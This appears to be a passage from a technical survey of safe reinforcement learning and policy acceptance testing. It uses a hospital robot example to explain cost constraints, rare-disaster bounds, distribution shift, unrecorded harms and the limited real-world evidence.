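*SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) studies how to collect such data while keeping harm close to that of a known default policy. Stated as a cost limit, its constraint is that the average expected cost of all episodes so far may exceed the default's by at most a fixed allowance. If the default is the corridor route, with 0.1 expected collisions per shift, and the allowance is 0.1, the average must stay at or below 0.2. A policy that always takes the lobby averages 0.5, so the hospital can run it in at most one shift in four and must use the corridor route in the rest. Testing the lobby policy for 600 shifts therefore takes at least 2,400 shifts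 in all.

SaVeR chooses the actions that are most informative about the policy being tested, rather than simply alternating between the two policies. This usually means sampling the actions with the most variable rewards more often. After $n$ steps, its excess squared error over a safe strategy that knows those variances in advance falls as $1/n^{3/2}$. Running only the policy being tested gives a slower rate of $1/n$.

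SaVeR estimates reward rather than cost, and it assumes that the transition probabilities and the default policy's cost are known. Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that in some problems no algorithm can collect the data efficiently while staying safe. If the only way to learn about a state is to pass through a dangerous one, choosing test episodes carefully doesn't remove the danger. They tested SaVeR only in simulation.

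### Rare disasters

The limit applies only to expected cost, so a robot that hits ten people in one shift out of 100 and no one in the other 99 can pass the test comfortably. The hospital needs a separate test that counts such shifts.

If 3,000 test shifts contain no disaster, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the disaster rate is about one in 1,000 shifts. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to that bound. At the upper bound, a hospital group with 100 robots each working three shifts a day could still have a disaster every three or four days on average. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million shifts without a disaster.

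One robot working three shifts a day needs almost three years to complete 3,000 shifts. Testing in a simulator is much faster, but it can't reveal a hazard that the simulator leaves out, such as a wheelchair that rolls backwards down a ramp.

### Changes after the test

All these bounds assume that the test episodes are independent and resemble those in which the policy will be used. GS and colleagues reset their simulator to a new random state before each episode, but a hospital can't do this. If the crowd on Monday predicts the crowd for the rest of the week, 600 shifts over 29 weeks may provide closer to 29 independent observations than 600.

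The mix of conditions can also change. Suppose the robot averages 0.1 collisions on quiet days and 0.85 on crowded ones. If one day in five is crowded during the test, the average is 0.25, which is within the limit. If a flu outbreak makes two days in five crowded, the average rises to 0.40. A longer test under the old conditions would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.25.

Some changes happen in response to the test itself. Chittepu and colleagues assume that the prompts in use resemble those in the test, and warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. GS and colleagues add random errors, but this doesn't cover people who look for inputs that make a policy fail. The hospital can repeat its test periodically, but it will learn about a change only after the robot has worked under the new conditions for a while.

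### Harm that the cost does not record

If the robot's bumper sensor misses half of all collisions, a recorded average of 0.25 means a true average of 0.5. Even a perfect sensor wouldn't record a patient falling while stepping out of the robot's way. A larger sample makes the estimate of recorded cost more precise, but doesn't account for the harm that goes unrecorded.

Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address harm the user never considered, and the diabetes experiment contains an example. The algorithm limited low blood sugar but often increased the time that the patient spent with high blood sugar, because the safety constraint did not cover it. When they constrained high blood sugar instead, each of the 27 candidates either violated the new constraint or lowered the reward, so the algorithm correctly returned no solution in all 32 trials.

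A learned cost can miss even harms that the user has considered. HC-RLHF's guarantee applies to the harmfulness score, so a harmful response that scores well counts as safe. As a partial check, Chittepu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare HC-RLHF's responses to 100 new prompts with Safe RLHF's. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. This supports the method, but a comparison between two models doesn't show that either is safe enough.

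### Evidence from real systems

Most of the evidence for these tests comes from simulators. Thomas and colleagues warn against using their insulin policies directly on patients and call for more realistic simulations before any clinical use. GS and colleagues say acceptance tests are needed in mobile networks, where operators buy control software from several vendors, but they ran their experiments on simulated control tasks.

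*Hi-CoLA* (2026) uses records from a real transit service whose buses can leave their fixed route. The method calculates a lower bound on a policy's performance from these records and trains the policy to raise that bound. The operator then compares the bound with a baseline to decide whether to deploy the policy. Because the bound is calculated from past records, it is a prediction, and only running buses under the new policy would show whether it holds.

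Wu and colleagues ran constrained policies on a live advertising system, but their best policy had not passed a test with a stated error probability before it went live. Their trial also risked a poor return on advertising, which a company can measure and refund more easily than a hospital can undo the harm from a collision.
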